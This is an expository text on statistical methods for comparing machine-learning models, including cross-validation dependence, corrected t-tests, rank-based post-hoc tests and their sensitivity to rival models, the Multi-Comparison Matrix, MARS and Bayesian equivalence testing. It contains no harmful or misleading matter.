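Corrections for multiple comparisons assume that each *p*-value is correct. When the rows of a score table are cross-validation folds, the *p*-values are usually too small. Researchers have known this since the 1990s and still disagree about what to do.

Any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share eight of their nine folds. If the data set happens to contain unusual cases that suit model A, those cases help A in nearly every run, so all ten scores shift in A's favour. A new sample from the same source would not contain those cases, and the advantage might vanish. A significance test estimates noise from the differences between the ten scores, so it misses any error they share.

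This affects rank tests and *t*-tests alike. Ash and colleagues call independence the most important assumption of both.

### Copying the six-site table

Dependence is most extreme when rows are exact copies of one another. Suppose the six-site table is repeated 16 times, giving 96 rows and 288 scores. The models still account for 2.13 per cent of the variation in the ranks. But *H*, corrected for ties, is that share multiplied by one less than the number of scores, so it rises from 0.36 to 6.12, and the *p*-value of the Kruskal-Wallis test falls from 0.83 to 0.047. The difference is now significant at the 0.05 level, although the copies add no information.

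Tests that use the blocks reach significance with even fewer copies. Model A beats model B at five sites out of six, and the sign test gives *p* = 0.22. If we duplicate the table, A wins on 10 rows out of 12 and *p* falls to 0.039.

Software can duplicate cross-validation scores by accident. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) studied voice recordings from 32 people, most of whom had Parkinson's disease. They used GroupKFold, a scikit-learn function that keeps all of one person's recordings in the same fold. Researchers often repeat cross-validation by shuffling the rows and splitting again, but GroupKFold assigns people to folds by how many recordings they have, so ten shuffles produced the same folds ten times. With a model that has no random element, the ten repeats would give ten copies of the same five scores.

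### Dietterich's five tests

Repeats that use a new random division of the data each time are more independent than copies but less independent than separate experiments. Dietterich's 1998 paper measured the effect of this partial dependence by simulation. He set up pairs of algorithms that were equally good on average, ran them on data sets of 300 cases, and counted how often each of five tests showed a difference.

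Two of the tests use a single split into training and test data. The test for a difference between two proportions treats the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets, and its Type I error rate was too high in some situations. McNemar's test uses only the test cases that exactly one model gets right, and its Type I error rate was low. However, because it uses one split, it cannot measure how much the result depends on the training data.

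Dietterich also tested two paired *t*-tests on repeated scores. The version with many random splits had a high false-positive rate, and he concluded that nobody should use it. The version with ten-fold cross-validation had a somewhat elevated false-positive rate but was the best at detecting real differences.

The fifth test was his own proposal, the 5×2 test. The researcher divides the data in half at random, trains on each half and tests on the other, and does this five times. Each repetition gives two differences between the models, and from these two a variance *s*². The statistic is

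t = (first difference of the first repetition) / √( average of the five *s*² )

which the researcher compares with a *t* distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The numerator is one difference out of ten because an average of all ten would bring the dependence back. The error rate was acceptable, but the result depends on which difference happens to come first. Ash and colleagues add that training on half the data gives poor estimates of performance, and that the test has too little power at the data set sizes they work with.

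### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, kept all the differences and enlarged the standard error instead. Suppose there are *J* differences, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. Then the variance of their mean is

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

The ordinary *t*-test estimates this by *s*²/*J*, where *s*² is the sample variance of the differences. On average *s*² equals σ²(1 − ρ), because the part that all the differences share does not contribute to the spread between them. The ordinary estimate is therefore too small by a factor of

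1 + Jρ / (1 − ρ)

The value of ρ is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio suggested the fraction of the data in each test set, which is also the share of one random test set that another random split tests again, on average. This turns ρ/(1 − ρ) into *n*(test)/*n*(train), and the corrected statistic is

t = mean difference / √( s² × (1/J + n(test)/n(train)) )

For example, suppose the 50 differences from five runs of ten-fold cross-validation have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary standard error is 0.040 × √(1/50) = 0.0057, which gives *t* = 4.42 and *p* ≈ 0.00005. The corrected version replaces 1/50 with 1/50 + 1/9, which raises the standard error to 0.0145 and gives *t* = 1.73 and *p* = 0.09.

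More repetitions would not make this result significant. As *J* grows, 1/*J* approaches zero but 1/9 remains, so if the mean and standard deviation stay the same, the corrected *t* can never exceed 1.9. The ordinary *t* grows without limit and would be about 20 after 100 runs.

We can also calculate how often the ordinary *t*-test would declare a difference between two equal algorithms at the 0.05 level, if ρ has the value that Nadeau and Bengio suggested and the differences are normal and equally correlated:

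| Design | Scores | True standard error divided by the ordinary one | Type I error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 5 folds | 5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| One run of 10 folds | 10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Five runs of 5 folds | 25 | 2.7 | 45% |
| Five runs of 10 folds | 50 | 2.6 | 44% |
| Ten runs of 10 folds | 100 | 3.5 | 57% |

The rate for one run of ten folds fits Dietterich's description of "somewhat elevated". With repeated runs, the test rejects in close to half of studies. Under the same assumptions, the sign test on 25 scores from five runs of five folds rejects in about 36 per cent of studies, so using ranks does little to fix the problem.

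### Why the folds cannot supply their own standard error

The correction relies on a guess for ρ. It would be better to estimate the variance from the scores themselves, but Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula can do this without bias for every problem.

In short, the argument assumes fold scores with mean μ, variance σ² and covariance τ. For *K* folds, the variance of the average is σ²/*K* + τ(*K* − 1)/*K*. An estimate of a variance has to use squares and products of scores. The square of a score has an expected value of σ² + μ², and the product of two different scores has an expected value of τ + μ². To match the σ² and τ terms, the squares need a total weight of 1/*K* and the products a total weight of (*K* − 1)/*K*. These weights add up to 1, so the expected value of the estimate also includes μ², which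 we cannot remove without changing the other two terms.

One data set gives us only one draw of the error that all the folds share, so we can't estimate the spread of that error. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) point out in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that Nadeau and Bengio had already proved a similar result for repeated random splits. Nadeau and Bengio's correction can therefore only be an approximation.

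### Replicability

Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Significance Tests for Comparing Learning Algorithms*, examined whether a test gives the same result for the same data and algorithms when the data are randomly divided in different ways. A test has low replicability if its result often changes with the division. Tests that use many repetitions were more replicable.

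The formula above shows why. The average of *J* scores has one part that is the same for everyone who uses this data set, with variance σ²ρ, and another that depends on the random splits, with variance σ²(1 − ρ)/*J*. If each test set holds 20 per cent of the data, the averages of two researchers who each use five random splits have a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rises to 0.86 with 25 splits each and 0.96 with 100.

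Agreement of this kind does not show whether the conclusion would hold for new data. In an invented example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier has an accuracy of about 88 per cent on 120 cases, and over 20 repetitions of five-fold cross-validation the accuracy varies with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points. But with 120 cases, the sampling error is about 2.9 points, and repeating the procedure does not reduce it. Reporting "88.3 ± 1.2" would understate the uncertainty by more than half.

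### Nested cross-validation as a way to measure the error

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2024), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, showed that ordinary confidence intervals from cross-validation can contain the true error much less often than they should. They also developed a method, nested cross-validation, to measure this shortfall from the data. It has two loops, like the nested cross-validation used for tuning, but serves a different purpose.

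The researcher sets one fold aside and runs a complete cross-validation on the others to estimate the model's error. The fold set aside then gives a second estimate from cases that played no part in the first. The squared difference between the two reflects the error of the cross-validation estimate plus the noise in the held-out fold. The researcher can calculate that noise and subtract it. Repeating this over all the folds and many random divisions of the data estimates how far cross-validation tends to be from the true error.

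In many of their examples, the resulting intervals had about the right coverage. But the method needs many training runs, since each held-out fold needs its own cross-validation. Ash and colleagues consider this too much computation for most work on predicting the properties of small molecules, and note that the method also limits the choice of performance measure.

### The dispute over 25 scores

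Ash and colleagues, who mostly work for drug companies, wanted a protocol that chemists would use. For their data sets, which typically have between 500 and 100,000 molecules, they recommend five runs of five-fold cross-validation, with all models on the same splits. They treat the resulting 25 scores per model as "sufficiently independent" for a standard test. One reason to want more than five scores is that the Wilcoxon test cannot give a p-value as low as 0.05 with a single run of five folds.

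The test they recommend is repeated-measures analysis of variance, the raw-score counterpart of the Friedman test, followed by Tukey's honestly significant difference test. For *k* models and *J* rows, Tukey's test declares two models different if their means differ by more than

Q × √( residual variance / J )

where the residual variance is what remains after allowing for rows and models, and *Q* comes from the distribution of the range of *k* normal values, with (*k* − 1)(*J* − 1) degrees of freedom for the noise. As with the Nemenyi test, the cut-off allows for all the pairs at once.

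On the six-site example, the residual variance is 0.00167 and *Q* is 3.88, so the cut-off is 0.065. The means differ by 0.067 for A and B, 0.117 for B and C, and 0.183 for A and C, so Tukey's test separates all three pairs, while the Nemenyi test separated only A and C. Tukey's test has more power here because it uses the raw scores, and the differences between models are nearly the same at every site. The result for A and B is fragile, though, because it depends on normality with only six rows.

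This calculation treats the sites as independent. If the six rows were the folds of one six-fold cross-validation, the Nadeau-Bengio formula would multiply the cut-off by 1.48, to 0.096, and A and B would no longer differ significantly.

Ash and colleagues prefer this procedure to rank tests for several reasons. Rank tests have less power on well-behaved data, give little information about the size of a difference, and make confidence intervals awkward to compute. A chemist needs to know, for example, that a new model finds 17 percentage points more of the soluble compounds, which can't be worked out from a gap of 0.8 in mean rank. Researchers also tend to choose rank tests because they mistakenly believe the tests make no assumptions. Ash and colleagues do recommend a rank-based procedure if the scores strongly violate the assumptions of their preferred one.

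Their argument for 25 scores rests on an experiment that used nested cross-validation as the reference. On data sets of representative size, five runs of five-fold cross-validation approximated it reasonably well, and estimated variance more stably and accurately than McNemar's test or the 5×2 procedure. This is evidence that the 5×5 design is better than those two, but it does not establish how often the whole procedure, with the 25 scores entered as independent rows, finds a difference between two equal methods.

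The Nadeau-Bengio formula gives a pessimistic answer. With 25 scores and a test set a quarter the size of the training set, the standard error should be √(1 + 25/4), or 2.7, times larger. We can apply this factor to an example from Ash and colleagues, which compares three models for predicting the solubility of 2,173 compounds. Two are versions of ChemProp, a neural network for molecules, and the third is LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

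| Comparison | Difference | Interval from Tukey's test | Interval 2.7 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, single-task ChemProp minus LightGBM | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Recall, multitask minus single-task ChemProp | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.06 | −0.13 to −0.03 |
| Precision, multitask minus single-task ChemProp | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.06 |

Recall is the share of the soluble compounds that a model finds, and precision is the share of its "soluble" predictions that are right. After the correction, both differences in recall can still be distinguished from zero, but the small difference in precision no longer can. So the dispute does not change the main conclusion of this example, but it matters for the small gains that many papers report.

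Other researchers apply the correction routinely. Datta and Miranda Soberanis decided against the Wilcoxon and Mann-Whitney tests for fold scores because these tests treat overlapping folds as independent and reject the null hypothesis too often. In one comparison, they chose 50 genetic measurements in blood either from the whole data set, which leaks information from the test cases, or inside each training fold. Over 15 folds, the first method gave an AUC of 0.998 and the second 0.711. Based on their interval, the ordinary *t* would be about 7, while the corrected *t* is 3.2. The difference is large enough to remain significant after the correction.

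In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) combined two neural networks that classify cells from cervical smears. The combination had a 43 per cent lower error than the best single network on one measure, which scores how well a model selects cases to refer to a human. However, no improvement on any measure was significant after the corrected *t*-test on 15 scores and Holm's procedure, and the smallest adjusted *p*-value was 0.168.

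Even the corrected test may give too many false positives for this design. The 15 scores came from five fixed folds, each with three training seeds, so scores from the same fold share all their training and test cases. Nadeau and Bengio intended their correction for fresh random splits, where the overlap is smaller.

On this evidence, treating 25 fold scores as independent rows is hard to defend when the differences are small. Ash and colleagues' objections to rank tests do not depend on treating the scores as independent. A researcher can compare pairs of models using corrected *t*-tests with Holm's adjustment and still report a difference in means with an interval.

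### How strongly the splits really depend on each other

The factor of 2.7 is only as accurate as the guess for ρ, and Eve and colleagues recently made measurements relevant to it. They measured how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give a score as precise as the average of several random splits, a ratio they call the sample gain. They took small study sets from large collections of data and used the remaining cases to establish each model's true error.

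Each test set held 20 per cent of the study set. If Nadeau and Bengio's value of ρ were exact, the sample gain could not exceed 5, and 200 splits would give 4.9. On simulated data with 1,000 training cases, ridge regression reached 4.8 and extremely randomised trees, a method that averages many decision trees, reached 4.9. A small neural network reached 10, and a regression on randomly generated features reached 15. In the experiments on real data, classifying tissue images and product reviews, the gain reached 11 after 20 splits.

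The usual correction is about right for algorithms whose models barely change when the training data change a little, and probably too severe for less stable ones. A gain of 15 after 200 splits implies a correlation of about 0.06 instead of 0.20. If differences between two models behaved in the same way, the ordinary standard error from 25 scores would be too small by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.7, and the Type I error rate would be about 22 per cent, still more than four times the intended rate. Applying this correlation to differences is uncertain, because the sample gain describes one algorithm at a time and leaves out variation in the quality of the trained models.

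Researchers can get an early indication from their own data of whether more splits will help. For the cases that two splits both test, they calculate the correlation between the two models' errors and multiply it by the test fraction. Eve and colleagues call the result the redundancy. A high value after three splits means that more splits will add little. Across 663 simulated settings, the redundancy had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the sample gain. New seeds on the same split cannot replace new splits, because they do not reduce the error that comes from which cases are in the test set.

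One of their experiments shows that using more splits can change which model looks better. They trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews to predict the star rating. BERT had a slightly higher mean accuracy because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed badly, but on a single split XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT in roughly 70 to 85 per cent of runs. Averaging 20 splits put BERT first in 56 per cent of runs, compared with 24 per cent for a single split. A rank test on the splits would tend to favour XLM-RoBERTa, while an analysis of variance would favour BERT.

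Eve and colleagues report that the averages put the models in the right order far more often than a significance test within one cross-validation run detected real differences. Using more splits did not help, as expected given the ceiling on the corrected *t*.

### Comparing two nearly identical models

Another approach calculates the standard error from the errors on single cases instead of from fold scores. Under certain conditions, the difference between the cross-validated error and the true error of the trained models is approximately normal in large samples, which gives valid confidence intervals. The main condition is stability, meaning that replacing one training case should hardly change the loss on a test case. The intervals are for the error of these particular models, not of the algorithm on new training sets.

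Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that two algorithms can each meet this condition while their comparison does not. Their example compares two fits of the Lasso with slightly different penalties. The Lasso is a form of linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and the penalty controls how strongly it does this.

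What matters is the ratio

r = n × γ / σ²

where *n* is the size of the training set, γ measures how much the loss changes when one training case changes, and σ² is the variance of the loss between test cases. The ratio must shrink to zero as *n* grows. For a single Lasso fit it does, because γ shrinks quickly and σ² stays roughly constant. For the difference between two fits, σ² shrinks too, in proportion to 1/*n*², since the two models become more and more alike. The numerator shrinks more slowly, and *r* grows at least as fast as √*n*. More data therefore make the comparison less stable in this sense.

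The proof requires at least one predictor with no real effect. A few training cases can determine whether the estimate for such a predictor falls just above or just below the threshold for being set to zero, and the two penalties put that threshold in slightly different places. People choose the Lasso to deal with such predictors, so the condition is ordinary.

Bayle and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with ten predictors, six of them irrelevant, ten folds, and samples from 100 to 100,000 cases. Intervals for one Lasso fit had the right coverage, but intervals for the difference between two fits were much too narrow, even at the largest sample size. The problem does not affect every algorithm. The comparison was stable for two ridge regressions, which shrink coefficients without setting them to zero, and for a close relative of the Lasso when every predictor had a real effect.

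Their results do not cover other algorithms, and they leave open whether an unstable comparison always gives invalid intervals. They do offer a safe alternative when each model is stable by itself. The researcher calculates a 97.5 per cent interval for each model's error, [*L*₁, *U*₁] and [*L*₂, *U*₂], and reports

[L₁ − U₂, U₁ − L₂]

as a 95 per cent interval for the difference. In large samples this interval contains the true difference at least 95 per cent of the time. It can be very wide, because it ignores the fact that two similar models make most of their errors on the same cases.

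## Re-analyses of benchmarks: when the verdict depends on the test or on the rivals

Separate data sets share no training cases, so a score table with data sets as rows avoids the dependence between folds. The conclusions can still depend on which test is used and, for some tests, on which other models are in the table. Several researchers have measured these effects by running the tests many times on real scores.

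### How often each test rejects on real data

For his resampling experiment, Demšar scored seven learning algorithms on 40 public data sets by ten-fold cross-validation. Four were decision-tree learners (C4.5, two tuned versions of it and a separate program), two were versions of naive Bayes, which treats the input variables as independent, and one classified each case by its ten nearest neighbours. For each pair of algorithms, he drew ten data sets at random 1,000 times and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis.

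The draws imitated a researcher who picks data sets that suit a favoured algorithm. The chance of drawing a data set was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−k × d))

where *d* is the favoured algorithm's lead in accuracy on that data set and *k* sets the strength of the bias. With *k* = 15, the value behind the counts below, a data set where the favoured algorithm leads by ten percentage points is 4.5 times as likely to enter the sample as one where it trails by ten.

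| Pair | Paired *t*-test | Wilcoxon | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, C4.5 with *m* tuned | 154 | 521 | 157 |
| C4.5 with *cf* tuned, naive Bayes | 335 | 804 | 423 |
| C4.5 with *cf* tuned, nearest neighbours | 167 | 720 | 229 |
| Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours | 2 | 102 | 1 |
| Average of all 21 pairs | 361 | 635 | 310 |

These are rejections per 1,000 draws. The Wilcoxon test rejected more often than the *t*-test for all 21 pairs. Dividing each difference by the two algorithms' average accuracy, to make data sets more comparable, hardly changed the *t*-test's results, which then averaged 347 rejections.

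Demšar published the results for the omnibus tests as curves, without counts. The Friedman test rejected more often than analysis of variance when the bias was weak and the algorithms were therefore similar. The two tests gave similar results when *k* was about 10 or higher. Among the post-hoc tests, Nemenyi's rejected more often than Tukey's.

He also measured replicability, the probability that two experiments on the same pair of algorithms give the same verdict. If a test rejects in *p* of *n* draws and fails to reject in the other *q*, this is

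R = (p(p − 1) + q(q − 1)) / (n(n − 1))

For C4.5 with and without tuning of *m*, the Wilcoxon test had a replicability of 0.50, the lowest value possible, so two researchers who each drew ten data sets would have agreed on whether to reject only half the time. The *t*-test and the sign test both scored 0.74, but only because they rarely rejected; a test that never rejects has a replicability of 1. On a second measure, based on how much the *p*-values varied, the Wilcoxon test did best for this pair, with 0.98 against 0.96 and 0.90. All these figures are somewhat too high, since two samples of ten from the same 40 data sets share at least 2.5 of them on average. Demšar advises using as many suitable data sets as possible.

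These counts don't show which test was right, and Demšar called asking that a "pointless exercise". An algorithm with many small wins and a few heavy losses can be significantly better by the sign test but not by the *t*-test, so whether the null hypothesis is true depends on which kind of difference the researcher cares about. Demšar could have built artificial classifiers with known error rates, as Dietterich did, but he would have had to assume how real scores behave, which was what he wanted to find out.

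His evidence that real scores break the *t*-test's assumptions is therefore indirect, because it rests on the Wilcoxon test's higher rejection counts. Some of those extra rejections could come from skewed differences, which can make the Wilcoxon test reject even when the average difference is zero.

### When a rival changes the verdict

The Nemenyi test compares two models by their mean ranks, and a model's rank depends on who else is in the table. Suppose the six-site study gains two models, D and E, which are slightly worse versions of model A. Their errors are 0.03 and 0.06 higher than A's at every site. The errors of A and B stay as they were, but the comparison between them does not:

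| Models in the study | Gap in mean rank between A and B | Critical difference | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.67 | 0.80 | No |
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 1.35 | No |
| A, B, D, E | 2.33 | 1.92 | Yes |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2.33 | 2.49 | No |

At the five sites where A beats B, D and E rank between them, so B falls to fourth place. At the sixth site, where B wins, D and E rank behind both, so B is only one place ahead of A. Adding D and E therefore widens A's lead over B in average rank. Model C always comes last, so it does not affect the gap, but like any extra model it raises the critical difference.

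Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, point out that the result of comparing two algorithms by mean ranks can easily depend on the other algorithms included, because researchers often publish a new algorithm together with weaker variants of it. In one of their examples, A has an accuracy of 50 per cent on ten data sets and 80 per cent on another ten, and B has the reverse. Any sensible test of A against B alone gives *p* = 1. When three particular rivals are added, the gap in mean rank between A and B is 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of 1.4, so B counts as significantly better under the mean-ranks test.

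Adding rivals can also hide a real difference between two algorithms. In a second example, B is usually better than A, and three other algorithms are far better than both. On 20 data sets, the sign test detects the difference between A and B in 94 per cent of simulations and the mean-rank test in 4.6 per cent, without any correction for multiple comparisons. The three strong algorithms don't change the gap in mean rank between A and B, but the mean-rank test assumes a variance of (*k*(*k* + 1)/6)/*N*, which is five times larger for five models than for two. B must therefore beat A on all 20 data sets for the mean-rank test to detect a difference, compared with 15 for the sign test.

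The third example uses real scores for seven classifiers on 54 data sets. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a refinement called hidden naive Bayes. The difference was not significant when the other rivals were two particular decision-tree programs (*z* = 2.46, cut-off 2.64), but it became significant when another Bayesian classifier replaced one of the trees (*z* = 3.06). It was significant for seven of the ten possible choices of two rivals from the other five classifiers. For 17 of the 21 pairs of classifiers, however, the verdict did not depend on the rivals, so the problem mainly affects pairs near the cut-off.

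Benavoli and colleagues also note that if all the models but one are equal, the Nemenyi test does not guarantee the intended family-wise error rate among the equal ones. Suppose model C always finishes between A and B, and A and B are equally likely to come first. A and B are then two places apart at every site, and the signed difference between their ranks has a variance of 4 instead of the 2 used in the test. With many sites, A and B come out significantly different in about 10 per cent of studies, or 8 per cent if the researcher first requires a significant Friedman test.

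They propose comparing each pair with a test that uses only those two models' scores, then correcting for the number of pairs. They recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test when the differences are roughly symmetric and the sign test otherwise. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the Wilcoxon test gives *p* = 0.0002 whichever other models are compared. With six sites and three models, this approach cannot find a significant difference, because the smallest *p*-value these tests can give is still too large after the correction.

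Dunn's test has the same weakness because of its pooled ranks. Suppose A has five training runs, B has five, and every A error is lower than every B error. Dunn's *z* depends on where a third model's five errors fall:

| Third model | Gap in mean rank between A and B | *z* | *p*, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.61 | 0.009 |
| Worse than both | 5 | 1.77 | 0.077 |
| Between A and B | 10 | 3.54 | 0.0004 |

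The Mann-Whitney test does not use the third model's scores, and its exact *p*-value is 0.008 in all three cases. It is used for independent groups, as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is for blocked scores.

### The Multi-Comparison Matrix

The *p*-value from a pairwise test does not depend on the other models in the study, but correcting for multiple comparisons brings that dependence back. In the six-site example, the difference between B and C is significant under the Wilcoxon test when only those two are compared, but not after Holm's correction when A is included.

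Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, measured how much this matters for programs that classify time series, such as heartbeats. They had published accuracies for over 20 classifiers on 108 data sets. In one experiment they kept four classifiers fixed, added every possible set of four others from the remaining 19, and ran Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction on all eight. The four fixed classifiers showed four different patterns of significant differences among themselves:

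| Pattern | Sets of rivals that produce it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| i | 123 | 3% |
| ii | 1,876 | 48% |
| iii | 680 | 18% |
| iv | 1,197 | 31% |

No single pattern appeared in most of the 3,876 studies, although the four classifiers had the same scores in all of them. Critical difference diagrams that use these corrected tests have a second problem, because they still place the models by mean rank. Replacing one weak rival, ResNet, with another, STSF, moved the classifier DrCIF from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it and made the difference significant. STSF is a weaker relative of DrCIF, as D and E are of model A in the example above.

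Their alternative is the Multi-Comparison Matrix, a grid with a row and a column for each model. Each cell gives the mean difference in score between two models, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected Wilcoxon *p*-value. For example, the cell for MultiROCKET against ROCKET, two related classifiers, shows a mean difference of 0.0119 in accuracy, 63 wins, 10 ties and 35 losses, and *p* = 0.0023. The matrix orders the models by mean score. Adding or removing a model changes only that model's row and column. A researcher who proposes a new method can show just that method's row.

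In the six-site example, the cell for A against B would show an RMSE difference of −0.07, five wins, no ties, one loss and *p* = 0.22, whether or not the comparison included C, D and E.

The drawback is that nothing controls the family-wise error rate. In the published matrix of five classifiers, eight of the ten pairs have *p*-values below 0.05, but only six would remain significant after Holm's correction. The two that would not are MultiROCKET against H-InceptionTime (*p* = 0.0149) and H-InceptionTime against InceptionTime (*p* = 0.0489).

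Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this for several reasons. They think the risk of error for each pair matters more than the risk for the whole study. A correction lets a researcher claim that a new method is "not significantly" worse than the best one by adding enough rivals. A proper correction would also have to count the variants that the researchers tried and discarded, which is seldom possible. Finally, researchers develop algorithms on the same benchmark that they later report, so the scores are not a random sample, and the *p*-value can only describe the strength of a difference within the benchmark. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025), a thesis that applies the matrix to all 128 data sets in the same archive, repeats this warning.

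The first two reasons are good for a reader who cares about one particular pair, but weaker for a reader who scans the grid for differences. The software encourages such scanning by printing every cell with *p* below 0.05 in bold. Adding a corrected *p*-value for the few comparisons planned in advance would serve both readers. Ordering the models by mean score also assumes that differences in accuracy mean the same thing on every data set, an assumption that rank tests are designed to avoid.

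### Ranks that allow for the size of the gap

Ranks treat a win by a hair and a win by a wide margin alike. Magnitude-Aware Rank Statistics, or MARS, which Rajabinasab and colleagues proposed in May 2026, multiplies each rank by a weight that depends on the scores. For a model with score *y* on a data set where the best score is *y*(max) and the worst is *y*(min), the weight is

w = (y(max) − y(min)) / (y − y(min))

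The best model has a weight of 1, and the weight grows as a model's score approaches the worst score. The formula would divide by zero for the worst model, so that model's weight is the largest other weight plus the biggest gap between neighbouring weights. If only one model scores above the worst, the worst has a weight of 2. A model's MARS score is its weighted rank averaged over the data sets, and lower is better.

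Rajabinasab and colleagues illustrate the method with six invented scenarios, each with 40 data sets. These are the accuracies in two of them, with the ranks and MARS scores that follow if every data set has exactly the printed accuracy:

| Scenario | | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wins, small losses | Accuracy on 20 data sets | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| | Accuracy on the other 20 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
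| | Mean rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| | MARS score | 1.52 | 3.75 | 9.80 |
| The survivor | Accuracy on 30 easy data sets | 0.950 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
| | Accuracy on 10 hard ones | 0.940 | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| | Mean rank | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| | MARS score | 7.0 | 8.9 | 17.7 |

In the first scenario, B's weight on the first 20 data sets is 0.65/0.20, or 3.25, so its rank of 2 counts as 6.5. A and B tie on mean rank, but MARS puts A well ahead. In the second scenario, mean ranks put C ahead of A, although C fails badly on the hard data sets. MARS puts A, which never fails, ahead of C. Most people would prefer the MARS ranking in both cases.

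But the scenarios were built to make ordinary ranks look bad, so they are little evidence of how MARS behaves elsewhere. Its significance threshold is the Nemenyi critical difference multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of the weighted ranks to that of ordinary ranks. This changes the units of the threshold but does not establish how weighted ranks vary when the models are equal, so it does not guarantee a 5 per cent error rate.

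The threshold also fails to separate A from B in either scenario, at least when accuracies are constant. In the first, the gap is 2.23, and the threshold is 3.50 if the standard deviation covers all 120 weighted ranks or 2.24 if it covers only the three averages. In the second, the gap is 1.9 and the threshold is at least 3.0. Rajabinasab and colleagues conclude that MARS isolates A as the winner both times, but this is true only of the order of the scores. The ordinary Wilcoxon test does separate A from B in the first scenario (*p* ≈ 0.006), because it ranks the 20 large differences above the 20 small ones.

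MARS also depends on the rivals, because its weights use the worst score in the pool. If we remove C from the survivor scenario, B's score becomes 1.75 and A's 3.25, which reverses their order. With only two models, the winner of each data set always gets 1 and the loser 4, so MARS ignores the size of the gap, as the sign test does. With three models, it can magnify trivial gaps. On the easy data sets, A trails the best model by 0.002, but its third place counts as 9 because it is the worst of the three.

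The sixth scenario is the most informative because it contains random noise and a known answer. Eight methods have different true accuracies, including 0.92 for method A and 0.85 for method D, and each score has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 40 data sets, the average difference between A and D is about 15 standard errors from zero. The standard analysis correctly declares all eight methods different. MARS does not separate A from D. It would be better to call this a missed difference, although Rajabinasab and colleagues treat it as useful caution because D might occasionally win.

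They still advise researchers to base strict decisions on Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, and they leave open whether MARS should replace ordinary ranks. They also state the main argument for ranks, that gaps on different data sets may not be comparable. For example, an increase in accuracy from 95 to 97 per cent removes 40 per cent of the errors, while one from 60 to 62 per cent removes 5 per cent, and the scores alone don't determine which improvement is larger. MARS measures each gap against the spread between the best and worst models on the same data set, so the result depends on how bad the worst model is.

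If a gap of a given size means the same thing in every row, as it might for forecasts of one quantity at similar sites, the mean difference with an interval is easier to interpret than a weighted rank. Otherwise, ranks are safer, and a table of the largest wins and losses will reveal any failures that the ranks don't show.

### Deciding that two models are equivalent

None of the tests so far can show that two models are equally good, since a large *p*-value may only reflect too little data. *Time for a change*, co-written by Demšar, recommends abandoning significance tests partly for this reason. It points out that two different algorithms almost never have exactly the same accuracy, so a test will reject the hypothesis of no difference given enough data sets.

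*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) reports simulations in which the real difference between two classifiers was trivial. The signed-rank test rejected the null hypothesis more often as the number of data sets grew, reaching about 25 per cent of simulations with 50 data sets. These rejections were correct, since the classifiers did differ, but they were of no practical use.

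In the alternative, the researcher first chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. *Time for a change* suggests one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. A Bayesian analysis, which updates a prior assumption with the data, then gives the probabilities that the first model is better, that the second is better, and that they are equivalent.

The Bayesian signed-rank test works as follows:

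1. List the differences between the two models, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, one for each data set. Add one imaginary difference, *z*₀ = 0, to represent the prior.
2. Draw random weights that add up to 1, one for each difference. On average the real differences have equal weights and the imaginary one has half as much.
3. Take every pair of differences, including each one with itself, and find their average. If the region runs from −*r* to *r*, the average falls below it, inside it or above it. Add the product of the pair's two weights to the total for that outcome.
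4. Note which of the three totals is the largest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (150,000 in the paper). The probability of each conclusion is the share of draws in which its total was the largest.

This is a signed-rank test because it averages pairs of differences, and the ordinary Wilcoxon statistic also equals the number of pairs whose average is positive. The Bayesian version does not require the differences to be symmetrically distributed. Its random weights represent uncertainty about how common each kind of data set is.

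The results for 54 data sets show what the method adds. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are refinements of naive Bayes, J48 is a version of C4.5, and grafted J48 adds branches to the finished J48 tree.

| First model, second model | Wilcoxon *p* | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | < 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
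| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |
| Hidden naive Bayes, J48 | 0.067 | 0.966 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| J48, grafted J48 | < 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

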